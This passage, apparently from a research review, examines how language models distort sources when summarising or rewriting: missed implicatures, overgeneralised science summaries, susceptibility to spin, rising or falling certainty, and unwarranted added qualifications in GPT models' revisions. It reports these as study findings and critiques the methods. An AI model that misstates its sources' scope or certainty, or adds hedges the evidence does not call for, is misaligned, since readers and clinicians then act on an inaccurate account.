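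*Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models* (Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues, 2026) compared people and models on 271 implicatures. The table shows how often each recognised the implied belief. Guessing would score 50%.

| Type of implicature | People | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| "Some" implying "not all" | 100% | 100% |
| Unstated causal links in newspaper articles | 90% | 94% |
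| Constructed conversations | 91% | 81% |
| Real telephone conversations | 78% | 60% |

The perfect score for "some" is less impressive than it looks, since two models also scored 100% without seeing the sentence. This may be because statements such as "Not all places nail them for tax" are plausible on their own. On real conversations, which a check on summaries of meetings or phone calls would have to handle, all but one of the models in the main comparison did worse than chance.

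### Cancellation and disagreement among readers

A critic might say that a faithfulness measure should leave out implicatures because they depend on the reader. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on implicature, theories like Grice's predict implicatures that nobody draws and often don't determine exactly what a speaker implied. "Charla reads a lot" clearly isn't a recommendation, but it could imply that she is lazy, dull or merely unremarkable. Speakers also have goals besides being informative, such as being polite. Havaldar and colleagues likewise accept that an implied entailment may follow for some readers and not for others, especially across cultures.

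Readers disagree about what a statement implies, which is a good reason not to treat every possible inference as an error. But they disagree much more in some cases than in others, and the people in Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues' study recognised the implicature "not all" every time. A measure could start with implicatures like this one and count others only if most readers drew them. Entailment checks have a milder version of the same problem, since annotators also disagree about what a source entails.

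Readers also know that summaries leave things out, so they infer less from an omission. A one-line summary that doesn't mention side effects hardly implies that there were none. But "Some patients improved" still implies that not all did, because "all" would have taken no more space.

The other part of the objection is that a writer can cancel an implicature. Someone who writes "Some patients improved" can add "in fact, all of them did" without contradiction, so the first sentence never committed them to "not all". But an implicature still misleads readers if the writer doesn't cancel it.

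Cancellation makes checking harder because what a sentence implies can depend on the text that follows it. A method that splits a summary into separate claims would lose the connection between "some" and the later correction. The same problem arises with sources. If a speaker says that some places charge a tax and then adds that they probably all do now, a summary shouldn't report that some places don't.

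Models often fail to make this adjustment. In real telephone conversations, people both recognised the implicature and became less confident of it after the cancellation in 72% of cases, while the best model did so in 40%. GPT-5.4 did so in only 32%, though it kept its original belief in 96% of cases when the next remark was irrelevant. Except with "some" and "all", most models fell short of a perfect score on recognising cancellations even when the implied belief was explicitly denied. A check built on such a model might therefore flag a summary for implying something that the summary's next sentence corrects.

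## Science summaries that generalise too widely

Summaries of research often turn a result about particular people into a general claim. According to one medical abstract, weekly doses of dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. In a summary by LLaMA 3.3 70B, dulaglutide "is an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. The summary leaves out the doses, the placebo and the length of the trial, so the result reads as a general fact about the drug.

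The example comes from *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025), which compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with their source texts. Of the summaries, 4,300 covered abstracts from leading journals such as *Nature* and *The Lancet*, and 600 covered full medical articles. Newer models have since replaced all ten.

### Three shifts in scope

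Two coders checked the results reported in each text for three kinds of broad claim and counted the text as generalised if it contained at least one. A third researcher coded 100 of the texts without knowing who or what had written them, and agreement was high (kappa between 0.79 and 0.95, where 1 is perfect). The table gives one example of each kind of claim.

| Shift | Abstract | Summary |
|---|---|---|
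| Quantified claim to generic | Disinformation had a measured effect on the participants' climate change beliefs. | Disinformation "significantly undermines individuals' beliefs in climate change". |
| Past tense to present | Drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" premature heartbeats than avoiding caffeine. | Coffee "does not significantly increase" them. |
| Description to recommendation | The results support the use of the Mediterranean diet in people who already have heart disease. | The diet "should be considered" as a preferred approach for these patients. |

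"Quantified" is used loosely here to include any claim about a specified group, such as the participants in a study. Some shifts are more serious than others. For example, the abstract about the Mediterranean diet already comes close to recommending it, so the summary goes only slightly further.

Peters and Chin-Yee counted overgeneralisations in two ways. A specific overgeneralisation is a summary that contains a broad claim when its source contains none. The overall count is the number of generalised summaries minus the number of generalised sources. For example, 20 of 100 medical abstracts and 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of them were generalised, so the overall count was 45. ChatGPT-4o had broadened 48 abstracts and narrowed three. The overall count can hide errors because narrowed summaries offset broadened ones. Claude 2 broadened 10 of 200 abstracts and narrowed 13, which gives an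 overall count of -3, though the paper lists it as zero.

### Differences between models and prompts

The table shows what percentage of 100 medical abstracts each of the six newer models broadened (specific overgeneralisations). The prompts asked only for a summary, told the model to "take a deep breath" and work step by step, or told it not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model | Simple prompt | Step by step | Accuracy |
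|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 71% | 57% | 73% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48% | 58% | 61% |
| DeepSeek | 29% | 51% | 67% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26% | not tested | not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22% | not tested | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14% | 26% | 8% |

By the overall count, the rate of overgeneralisation was 26% to 73% for the three worst models, depending on the prompt, and -1% to 20% for the Claude models. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude for summarising science because its summaries did not differ significantly from the abstracts. But Claude 3.7's overall count of 20 was one below that of ChatGPT-4.5, which they list among the models that differed significantly. Claude's count also rose over three versions, from -1 to 11 to 20.

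The paper's claim that newer models tend to do worse rests mainly on LLaMA 3.3 and ChatGPT-4o. With the simple prompt, the older GPT-4 Turbo had an overall count of 30 on the same abstracts, higher than DeepSeek's 26 and ChatGPT-4.5's 21.

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries of full articles with summaries that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds that a summary was generalised were 4.85 times as high for the models as for the experts. Odds are the share of summaries with a broad claim divided by the share without one, so this doesn't mean that the models overgeneralised five times as often. If 30% of the experts' summaries were generalised, for instance, the models' share would be about 68%. The 4.85 is an average, and individual models ranged from about twice the experts' odds for one version of GPT-4 Turbo to 29 times for DeepSeek.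 The comparison didn't include any Claude model, and its experts were careful specialists writing for other specialists, so university press offices might have overgeneralised more.

The accuracy prompt nearly doubled the odds of a broad claim overall, although it seems to have helped with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracies may have made them more likely, much as telling people not to think of a pink elephant makes them think of one. They didn't test this explanation, and they tried only one wording.

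Lowering the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, did help. The odds of a broad claim were 76% lower at temperature 0 than at 0.7. Developers can easily make this change, but many chatbot websites don't let users adjust the setting.

### Is a change of tense a fault?

These results depend on tense more than they first appear to. The paper breaks down the shifts by type for the four older models. Under every prompt, the number of specific overgeneralisations equals the number of summaries that moved from the past tense to the present. The two numbers probably match because Peters and Chin-Yee define generics as present-tense statements, and recommendations are usually in the present tense too. Their score therefore comes close to counting the summaries that introduce a present-tense claim.

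In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, a blog post about the study, Grawitch argues that such changes may be a normal part of summarising. He says that abstracts are unusually cautious, while the discussion sections of papers routinely generalise much further. Readers expect a summary, like a discussion section, to help explain what the results mean. The study can show that a summary departs from the wording of an abstract, but not whether the broader claim is unreasonable.

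Peters and Chin-Yee accept that broad claims can be both warranted and useful, and they did not judge whether the evidence supported them. They argue that a model asked only for a summary should keep to the scope of the original, since the researchers may have avoided a broader claim for lack of evidence. This is a good rule because a reader who sees only the summary can't tell which generalisations came from the researchers and which from the model.

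A change of tense may not break the rule. "The drug reduced pain in adults with arthritis" and "The drug reduces pain in adults with arthritis" describe the same drug, effect and patients, and many readers would act on them the same way. The coffee example is worse, because a trial that finds no significant difference hasn't shown that coffee has no effect. The dulaglutide summary is worse still, because it also omits the conditions under which the drug worked. It would be more useful to score lost conditions and populations separately from changes of tense.

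Grawitch's premise about abstracts is also doubtful. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) had a language model rate how strongly papers in eight journals stated their main result in different sections. In the six journals outside the humanities and social sciences, papers stated it most weakly in the discussion section. A summary that matches the abstract may therefore still overstate the paper. Thelwall used only one model as judge and journals from only one publisher, so the finding may not hold for the elite medical journals in the 2025 study.

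### How people and models interpret generics

How much tense matters depends partly on how readers interpret it. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) showed 18 research conclusions to 192 laypeople and 240 people with postgraduate degrees, mostly in psychology or biomedicine. Each conclusion appeared as a generic ("Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events"), in the past tense or with a hedge. Participants rated how widely the conclusions applied and how credible they were on five-point scales. The researchers also collected 50 sets of ratings each from ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1.

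Across all groups, participants judged that generics applied more widely than past-tense claims, by 0.36 points. But the difference was much larger for psychologists and biomedical researchers than for laypeople, who thought past-tense claims applied nearly as widely as generics. Peters and colleagues conclude that writing in the past tense may not reliably stop the public from overgeneralising.

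This weakens the case for one remedy in the 2025 paper, which suggests that developers could add a hidden instruction to summarise results in the past tense. The instruction would almost guarantee a better score because of how the score works, but it might do little for lay readers. It would at least not make summaries less credible, since participants found past-tense claims very slightly more credible than generics.

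The models rated generics as more widely applicable than laypeople did, by 0.25 points for ChatGPT-5 and 0.53 for DeepSeek. Psychologists and biomedical researchers rated them lower than laypeople did. The gap between models and laypeople was larger for credibility, which ChatGPT-5 rated a full point higher. The high ratings may be correct, because a lot of other research may support claims like the one about statins. DeepSeek often cited related findings to justify its ratings.

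Participants also chose the wording they thought best for a statistically significant result with a medium-sized effect. Of the people who expressed a preference, 64% chose "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment" and only 6% chose the generic "XYZ is an effective treatment". ChatGPT-5 chose the generic in 52% of its answers, often on the grounds that hedging would make the message harder for non-experts to interpret. DeepSeek chose the generic in only 4% of its answers, "suggests" in 56% and the past tense in 40%. These preferences may help explain why some models write so many generics, but choosing a sentence is a different task from summarising, and the study didn't test whether models that prefer generics also use more of them in summaries.

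### Newer systems

Nobody seems to have repeated the 2025 study in full on current models. Grawitch tried its prompts on the paper itself with ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The broad claims did not reliably appear, but he calls this test anecdotal. Larger tests of more recent systems, which cover research reports and literature searches, show that the problem persists.

In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) examined reports that AI agents wrote from many sources. They call a conclusion "smoothed" if part of it has support but the whole is stronger or broader than the cited documents warrant. A common form of smoothing removes the conditions under which a result held. For example, one agent wrote that a family of image models was less prone to overfitting (learning the training examples too closely to work well on new ones),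 although the evidence showed that they can be more prone to it when data are scarce.

To find such conclusions, one AI agent searches the cited documents for evidence that supports each conclusion, and another searches for evidence that limits or contradicts it. A model judge then compares the conclusion with all the evidence and scores it from 1 (not smoothed) to 5. On the largest set of questions, the share of conclusions scoring 3 or more was 27% for GPT Sol 5.6, 29% for GPT Luna 5.6, just over half for Claude Opus 5.5, about 60% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. Claude's advantage in the 2025 study doesn't carry over to this task.

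The true rates may be lower, because a human annotator gave a score of 3 or more to only 62% of the conclusions that the judge had scored that high. The task is subjective, though, and the judge agreed with this annotator about as often as two annotators agreed with each other.

Instructions to match claims to the evidence helped here rather than backfiring, and they worked best when the agent also had the full text of its sources. The instructions alone reduced the share of smoothed conclusions from 61% to 44% for Sonnet 5 and from 29% to 26% for Luna. Adding the full documents lowered the shares to 25% and 12%. The agents had originally worked mostly from search results, and Sonnet 5 had opened only 2% of the pages it cited, so it couldn't report limitations that appeared only in the full text of the others.

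A separate check of each source may work better than a warning in the prompt. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) asked six leading systems whether anyone had already studied particular research questions. Forty of the questions came from newly accepted conference papers, which he kept out of the search results. The answers often overstated how much of the question earlier papers had covered. For example, GPT-6-Sol said one paper had largely settled a question about predicting what personal information people will share, but that paper had tested different privacy settings and used much more data about each person.

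For these 40 questions, the systems' answers contained 43 claims that a cited paper answered the question or differed from it in only one main respect. An independent check found 34 of these claims wrong. When the systems checked the cited papers separately, they rejected 31 of the 34. In another part of the study they kept 230 of 245 correct claims, so the rejections were not just a general tendency to reject claims. Zyskind used the separate checks to rebuild the answers from a template, which made them much clearer about what was still unknown. Developers could check summaries in the same way, though this would take extra model calls.

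### Summaries of clinical trials

*Faithful by Design* (Williams, 2026) tested summaries of 200 trials from ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each summarised every trial for doctors, patients and insurers, for a total of 1,800 summaries. Williams prompted the models to use only the trial record and to say when data were missing, and set the temperature to 0.

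One annotator scored 51 of the summaries on six aspects of faithfulness, from 1 (a clear violation) to 3 (fully faithful). Unsupported claims scored worst, with an average of 1.55, followed by factual accuracy at 2.29. Evidently, a low temperature and strict instructions aren't enough to stop a model from adding unsupported claims. But the sample was small, and no second annotator scored it, so it's unclear whether others would agree. "Unsupported claims" is also a broader category than overgeneralisation, and includes additions such as an explanation of how a drug works.

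Williams also scored every summary with a small entailment classifier. Its scores had almost no correlation with the annotator's ratings for unsupported claims (-0.06), although a sample of 51 summaries could easily miss a weak correlation. Williams's explanation is that entailment measures whether a claim is consistent with the source, so a plausible addition can pass. But a claim can be consistent with the source without being entailed by it, and a working classifier should give such an addition a low score.

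More likely, this classifier couldn't detect support in the trial records. It gave the summaries average entailment scores of only 0.16 to 0.25 out of 1, so it must have scored many accurate sentences low. The result is evidence against this classifier, not against entailment checks in general. It also casts doubt on Williams's proposed remedy of giving the models related medical abstracts. This raised the average entailment score by 0.0125, but the score doesn't seem to track the most common fault.

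### When the source itself exaggerates

A summary that repeats an exaggeration from its source counts as faithful if the source is the standard. This matters in medicine because researchers often present disappointing results in a favourable light, a practice called spin. Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster (2026), in *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models*, describe three main kinds: misleading reporting, such as leaving out an outcome that did not improve; drawing conclusions that the results don't justify; and extending the results to other groups of patients. They cite audits that found spin in 47% to 71% of abstracts of trials that failed to confirm their hypothesis.

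Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Web of Words*, tested how spin affects language models. They used 30 cancer trial abstracts, each in its original form with spin and in a neutral version written for an earlier study. One trial compared two breast cancer treatments and found no significant difference in how long they held back the disease. The original abstract concluded that treatment A was "at least as effective" as treatment B, with results "slightly favoring" it. The neutral version concluded that A was not more effective than B.

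Yun and colleagues asked 22 models to rate from 0 to 10 how likely the treatment was to benefit patients. On average, the ratings were 3.38 points higher for the version with spin. The models were clearly much more susceptible to spin than the human experts in the earlier study, whose ratings differed by only 0.71 points. The ideal difference may not be zero, because some neutral versions also restore results that the original left out, such as the slightly higher number of deaths on treatment A in the breast cancer trial.

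The spin also carried over when the models rewrote the abstracts in plain language for a ten-year-old. Three model judges rated the treatments as 2.5 to 4.3 points more beneficial when the original abstract had spin. No human readers rated these summaries, so the effect on patients is unknown.

Even models that were good at recognising spin were more susceptible to it than the experts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, detected spin in abstracts with 97% accuracy, compared with an average of 67% for all the models. The most effective prompt asked the model to decide whether the abstract contained spin before rating the treatment, which reduced the average difference from 3.38 to 1.14 points. The prompt helped less on a larger set of 150 abstracts from other fields, with neutral versions written by GPT-4o. Yun and colleagues tried it only on ratings, so it may not remove spin from summaries.

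A summary that removes spin by silently correcting the authors' conclusion no longer reports what they concluded. A better summary of the breast cancer abstract would attribute the favourable conclusion to the authors and add that the main comparison found no significant difference. Both statements are in the source, so this summary would be faithful, and it would not mislead readers about the treatment.

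That won't work if the abstract leaves out the disappointing result. To detect the omission, a system has to compare the outcome a trial set out to measure with the outcome it reports. Ajdovec and colleagues had small open models judge whether pairs of outcomes matched. A majority vote of three models was right 90% of the time, but always answering "different" would have scored 79%. Older models trained specifically for the task had done better, though on a somewhat easier version of the data.

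## Rewriting that turns “may” into “is”

A rewrite can keep the scope of a claim and still make it sound more certain. One chest X-ray report says there "could be tiny pleural effusions" (a little fluid around the lungs). A language model paraphrased the sentence, then paraphrased its own paraphrases. The wording changed from "could be" to "may be present" and finally to "are present". A doctor might order another scan after reading the first version but would think the question settled after reading the last.

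Belem and colleagues call such a change certainty distortion, and measure how often models make it when asked to paraphrase, simplify or report a text. Their study builds on research into how people exaggerate science and on earlier programs that rate how certain a sentence sounds.

### Exaggeration in press releases and news

In *Association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) compared 462 press releases from leading British universities with the papers they announced and with 668 news stories. For studies that had found only a correlation, they rated the main claim on a seven-point scale that ranks "drinking wine might increase cancer risk" below "can increase", and "can increase" below "increases". A third of the press releases made a stronger causal claim than the paper. When the press release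 overstated the claim, 81% of the news stories did too, compared with 18% when it didn't. Much of the exaggeration in the news therefore seems to start at the universities.

In *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (2016), Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues found that press releases from journals such as *Nature* and *The Lancet* overstated causal claims less often, in 21% of cases. Only about one press release in seven included a caveat. Those that did got no less coverage, and the resulting news stories were much more likely to include a caveat too. Bratton, Adams and colleagues report in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (2020) that universities later overstated causal claims less often.

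Coding one press release with its paper and news stories took three to four hours, so other researchers trained classifiers to rate certainty automatically. For *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications*, Pei and Jurgens (2021) had people rate the certainty of scientific findings on a six-point scale. The number of hedges in a sentence had a correlation of only 0.55 with these ratings. For example, "Further research is necessary to understand whether this is a causal relationship" is plainly uncertain but contains none of the hedges on their list. Their best type of classifier reached an average correlation of 0.63 with the human ratings.

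Pei and Jurgens then applied a classifier to 6,586 findings that appeared in both an abstract and a news story, and the news versions sounded less certain. This seems to contradict the research on press releases because the two measure different things. Sumner and colleagues rated the strength of causal claims, while Pei and Jurgens rated certainty of every kind. A reporter who writes "roughly a third" instead of an exact percentage lowers the certainty score without changing the strength of the causal claim.

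For *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings* (2024), Wührl, Wright and colleagues had people rate 800 findings and the matching sentences from news stories and tweets. Certainty differed in 60% of the pairs. The report was more certain in 33%, which leaves about 27% where it was less certain. The raters agreed only weakly and rated each sentence separately, so disagreement alone would produce many apparent changes. There is good evidence that people overstate causal claims in science, but it's much less clear that they make findings sound more certain overall.

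### How the study measures certainty

For a source and its rewrite, Belem and colleagues define

certainty difference = certainty of the rewrite − certainty of the source

Certainty distortion is the share of rewrites for which this difference isn't zero, so a slight change counts as much as a large one. The upward part is the share that sound more certain than their source, and the downward part is the share that sound less certain. If 30 of 100 rewrites sound more certain, 20 less certain and 50 the same, distortion is 50%, of which 30 points are upward and 20 downward.

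A simple way to measure a change in certainty is to score each text separately and subtract. Belem and colleagues tried this with both earlier kinds of classifier, using scientific sentences that two language models had edited to sound more or less certain. The classifiers detected some drops in certainty but mostly missed the rises, because they already gave many of the original sentences nearly the top score. For example, a sentence in which some findings "suggested the importance" of the liver in a disease scored 0.997, and the edited version, in which the findings "strongly support" this, scored only 0.999.

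The study therefore compares the two texts directly. A model judge, GPT-5.4-mini, receives them as Text A and Text B without being told which is the original. It reasons about the wording of each, then rates A or B as sounding "clearly" or "slightly" more confident, or finds no clear difference. Model judges can favour a text because of its position, so the study runs each pair in both orders. If the judge picks the same text both times but with different strength, the weaker rating counts. If it picks a different text each time, the pair counts as unchanged.

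To validate the judge, 129 people each rated 20 of 240 pairs, so a pair had about 11 ratings on average. Agreement was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.25. The rank correlation between a typical rater's answers and the average of the other raters' answers was 0.34, while the judge's correlation with the human average was 0.47. The judge also did better than a classifier modelled on Wührl and colleagues' work.

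This makes the judge a reasonable substitute for one rater, but not for the average of eleven. The human raters saw only scientific findings and their rewrites, so the radiology results depend on a judge that nobody compared with people on radiology text.

The judge probably also reports some changes that aren't there. In an early test, it compared 100 pairs that were meant to sound equally certain and reported a difference in 13, rating the edited version as more certain in nine of them. People had trouble agreeing about such pairs too, and the final prompt was somewhat different, so 13% is only a rough guide to the error rate. But even a model that preserved certainty perfectly would probably score above 0%.

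### Results by task and model

Five models rewrote 397 scientific findings and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports, half of which a classifier had rated as uncertain. For each finding, the models wrote a paraphrase and a sentence suitable for *The New York Times*. For each radiology sentence, they wrote a paraphrase and a version in plain language. The last two columns of the table give the ratio of rewrites that sounded more certain to those that sounded less certain.

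| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, news | Radiology, paraphrase | Radiology, plain language | Rises per fall, science | Rises per fall, radiology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% | 2.0 | 1.9 |
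| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Most models raised certainty more often than they lowered it. The exceptions were GPT-5.4-nano, which raised and lowered it about equally often on science, and Llama, which did both equally often on science and lowered certainty more often in radiology.

News rewriting caused the most distortion. In one original text, some studies "provide evidence" that growth factors can make an amputation wound regenerate. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that "Scientists have discovered" this, while GPT-5.4-nano, which had the lowest distortion rate on this task, kept "provide evidence".

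The high percentages include many slight changes. If we count only the pairs that the judge called "clearly" different, distortion in news rewriting falls to between 4.3% and 15.6%, depending on the model. By this standard, four of the five models still raise certainty more often than they lower it. Some of the study's examples of added certainty are also minor, such as changing "We show" to "Our findings demonstrate".

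The prompts may also have encouraged distortion. Belem and colleagues say that paraphrasing gives a model little reason to alter the content, but their prompt for scientific findings told models to avoid copying phrases from the source. A model that follows this instruction has to replace "may" or "suggests", and few substitutes express exactly the same degree of certainty. The radiology prompt had no such instruction, which could explain part of the gap between the two fields. Belem and colleagues instead suggest that models may have seen similar scientific claims in training and fall back on familiar, more confident wording, whereas they have no prior information about an individual patient. Neither explanation has been tested directly.

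Very uncertain findings have more room to gain certainty than confident ones, so Belem and colleagues compared the least certain quarter of the findings with the most certain quarter. Every model except GPT-5.4-nano raised the certainty of 50% to 75% of the least certain findings but lowered the certainty of only 20% to 50% of the most certain ones. Claude and Gemini made about a fifth of the most certain findings even more certain.

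The same judge found certainty distortion in 23.9% of the human-written news sentences about these findings, well below the rate for any of the models. But the comparison favours people, because the study kept only findings whose news sentence had scored at least 4 out of 5 for similarity to the original. That filter removed looser human versions and wasn't applied to the models' sentences. Journalists also had other aims and more context than a single sentence. Belem and colleagues present the figure only as a rough check. A fair test would give people and models the same sentences and instructions.

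The 23.9% is also far below the 60% that Wührl and colleagues reported for pairs from the same collection. Their sample included tweets and left out nearly identical sentences, but the difference in method probably accounts for much of the gap. Rates from the two studies shouldn't be compared.

### Repeated rewriting

Text often passes through a model more than once, for example when a researcher uses one to polish an abstract and a reader then uses one to summarise it. Belem and colleagues simulated this by having each model paraphrase its own output up to five times, and compared every version with the original.

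Nearly all the distortion of scientific findings came with the first paraphrase, but the distortion of radiology sentences kept growing with further paraphrases. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the radiology sentences after one paraphrase and of 40% after five. The share that sounded less certain than the original hardly changed, so decreases in certainty didn't offset the increases.

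The radiology sentences contained about three times as many expressions of uncertainty per 100 words as the scientific ones (4.84 against 1.54), so the models had more hedges to weaken a little at a time. This is a plausible explanation, but the two kinds of text differ in many other ways.

Published writing may already show a similar effect. *SciZoom* (2026), which collects machine-learning papers from before and after language models came into wide use, reports that hedging words in abstracts fell by 22.8%, from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words. Authors who edit with language models could have caused this, but so could a change in what conferences reward.

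### Larger and newer models

Larger models were not reliably better. In news rewriting, distortion fell from 74.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 55.7% for Claude Opus 4.7, and from 75.3% to 69.5% between two Gemini models. But it was slightly higher for GPT-5.4 (46.1%) than for its smallest version (44.3%). On radiology paraphrases, Claude Opus 4.7 was barely better than Haiku.

The totals don't show that the direction of the change differs within the GPT family. GPT-5.4 made 15.1% of the news sentences more certain, so it must have made about 31% of them less certain. The bias towards certainty in most of the small models therefore doesn't hold for all models.

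Newer GPT models can weaken claims much more when a request invites it. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, gave 12 models 77 paragraphs from computer science papers and asked for revisions that would hold up under peer review. GPT-5.5 and later versions clearly qualified claims more than the authors had, without support in the paragraph. GPT-6-astra did this most, weakening or narrowing 38% of the authors' claims and retracting another 8%, for example by writing that the results did not establish them. When the prompt asked only for polishing, none of the models added these qualifications.

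Some of this caution was justified. Two PhD students checked rewrites from a prompt that told the model to address a reviewer's likely concerns. Both classed 18 of GPT-6-astra's changes as retractions, and they agreed that the full paper warranted 13 of these and that one was unnecessary. But they found 36 of 60 added qualifications redundant, because a careful reader would learn nothing new from them.

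When Liao and colleagues had another model delete the redundant qualifications, AI reviewers' overall scores fell by 0.82 points out of 10, though the deletions also shortened the text, which may have affected the scores. But four human readers found the qualified versions harder to read and thought the authors less certain. A developer who trained a writing model on AI reviewers' scores could easily end up with a model that hedges too much.

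### Whole documents

Belem and colleagues also had the five models paraphrase and summarise 500 academic abstracts, and paraphrase and simplify the findings sections of 800 radiology reports. The judge first matched the claims or sentences that appeared in both texts, then compared their certainty. It found changes in 15% to 25% of the claims from abstracts, with 3 to 11 times as many rises as falls. In the radiology reports, it found changes in only 2% to 5% of sentences. The researchers treat these results as preliminary because they haven't compared this version of the judge with human ratings.

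*Possible or Definite?* (Du, Lu and Qu, 2026) found a much worse problem in clinical text than the low rate for radiology reports would suggest. The study used 1,200 documents in which a program had marked 9,184 phrases such as "possible pneumonia", and sorted the phrases into five levels, from confident denials to conditions that a doctor only wanted to check for. Three models summarised the documents for other clinicians and rewrote them for patients. Without special instructions, the models kept the original level less than half the time and turned about two in five phrases into definite statements.

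Claude Haiku 4.5 took part in both studies, so the choice of models can't be the main reason for the difference. The difference more likely comes from what each study counts. Belem and colleagues average over all the matched sentences in a report, and most of those state plain observations. If one sentence in ten contains a hedge, and a model drops that hedge half the time, the average is only 5%. Du and colleagues count only the marked phrases, so their rate is more useful to a doctor who wants to know how often models keep the word "possible". Their rate may be somewhat too high, because reviewers found that the program had marked only 82% of a sample of phrases correctly.

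### Attempts to reduce distortion

Belem and colleagues added three instructions, one at a time, to the prompts for scientific findings: preserve the meaning, don't hallucinate, and preserve the degree of certainty. Averaged over the five models, the three together reduced distortion from 64.3% to 41.9% in news rewriting and from 50.6% to 40.1% in paraphrasing. In news rewriting, the first two instructions had already reduced it to 47.3%, so most of the improvement came before the prompt mentioned certainty.

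The instruction about certainty mainly changed the balance between the two kinds of error. With all three instructions, the share of paraphrases that sounded too certain fell from 26.7% to 19.4%, while the share that didn't sound certain enough fell only from about 24% to 21%. Two in five paraphrases still differed from their source in certainty, which a developer who looked only at average certainty would miss. Some of those differences may be the judge's mistakes.

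Du and colleagues also told models to keep uncertain statements uncertain, but this did not fully prevent distortion either. Narrowing the task may not be enough. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked models to correct only the grammar of essays and found that the models still changed the meaning significantly.

Greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next word, increased distortion by 9% to 20%, mostly by adding certainty. In Peters and Chin-Yee's study of science summaries, however, a low temperature reduced overgeneralisation. Developers who lower the temperature to reduce overgeneralisation may therefore increase distortion of certainty.

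Belem and colleagues suggest showing models examples of good rewrites, training them to preserve the original's level of certainty, or having a judge reject rewrites that change it. They haven't tested any of these. Rejecting bad rewrites seems the most practical, since the judge already exists. But if developers used that judge to choose the rewrites, they would need people or a different judge to find out whether the rewrites had improved.

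### Possible causes

Shortening a sentence can easily remove a hedge, and shorter rewrites did gain certainty more often, but length doesn't fully explain the change. For several models, about half of the news rewrites that stayed within one word of the original length still sounded more certain than the source.

Random word choice can't be the main cause either, because distortion increased under greedy decoding, which removes most of the randomness. Belem and colleagues tested whether models strengthen claims they agree with and weaken those they disagree with. They asked the models how far they supported or opposed each finding and compared the answers with the changes in certainty. The correlation was about −0.1, so the models' stated views explain almost none of these changes.

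The conventions of journalism may have a larger effect. Models presumably learn from news stories that scientists "discover" things, and the four models that distorted news sentences most also wrote this way. Journalistic conventions can't explain why paraphrases also gained certainty. But Liao and colleagues' results support the broader idea that models adapt their certainty to the kind of writing requested, since the same GPT models added doubts for a reviewer but not when polishing.

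Training on human preferences is another possible cause. If people reward answers that sound decisive, models may learn to sound decisive when they rewrite other people's text too. The study didn't test this, but comparing the same model before and after this training would be one way to do so.

### Would an entailment check notice?

Belem and colleagues measured how similar the texts were in meaning by comparing numerical representations of them, and didn't run an entailment check on the rewrites. Similarity stayed high even when certainty changed. But this measure is a poor test of certainty, because it was also close to its maximum for the sentences deliberately edited to sound more or less certain.

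The study therefore doesn't show that distorted rewrites would pass an entailment check. But even a perfect check would accept most rewrites that weakened a claim, and such rewrites made up between a third and just over half of the distortions in the scientific tasks. It would also correctly accept harmless changes, such as replacing "show" with "demonstrate".

The edited sentences would help test whether existing entailment classifiers notice a dropped hedge, which Chen and colleagues tested only for model judges. There are nearly 800 pairs in each direction, and the researchers have released their data. Someone could give a classifier each original as the source and count how many of the strengthened versions it accepts. Many of the edits only add a word such as "clearly", so it would be best to score those separately from the ones that remove a "may".

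Another option is to ask a model judge about certainty directly. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) includes six checklist questions about this, such as whether a summary omits hedging language from the source. Four of the six cover only added certainty, so a summary that made an established result sound doubtful would pass those four.

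## Order, emphasis and tone in text written for an institution

A model can also change the impression a text gives without changing how certain or how broad any claim sounds. One health plan has an out-of-pocket maximum of $8,900, the most a family would pay in a year for covered care. When asked for a neutral summary, a model listed the figure without comment. The same model, writing for a programme that wanted more families to enrol, called the maximum "just $8,900". An entailment check would accept the figure in both versions, even though "just" implies that the amount is small.

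In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) tested how far models make such changes when they write for an institution with a stake in the reader's decision.

### The same facts under two prompts

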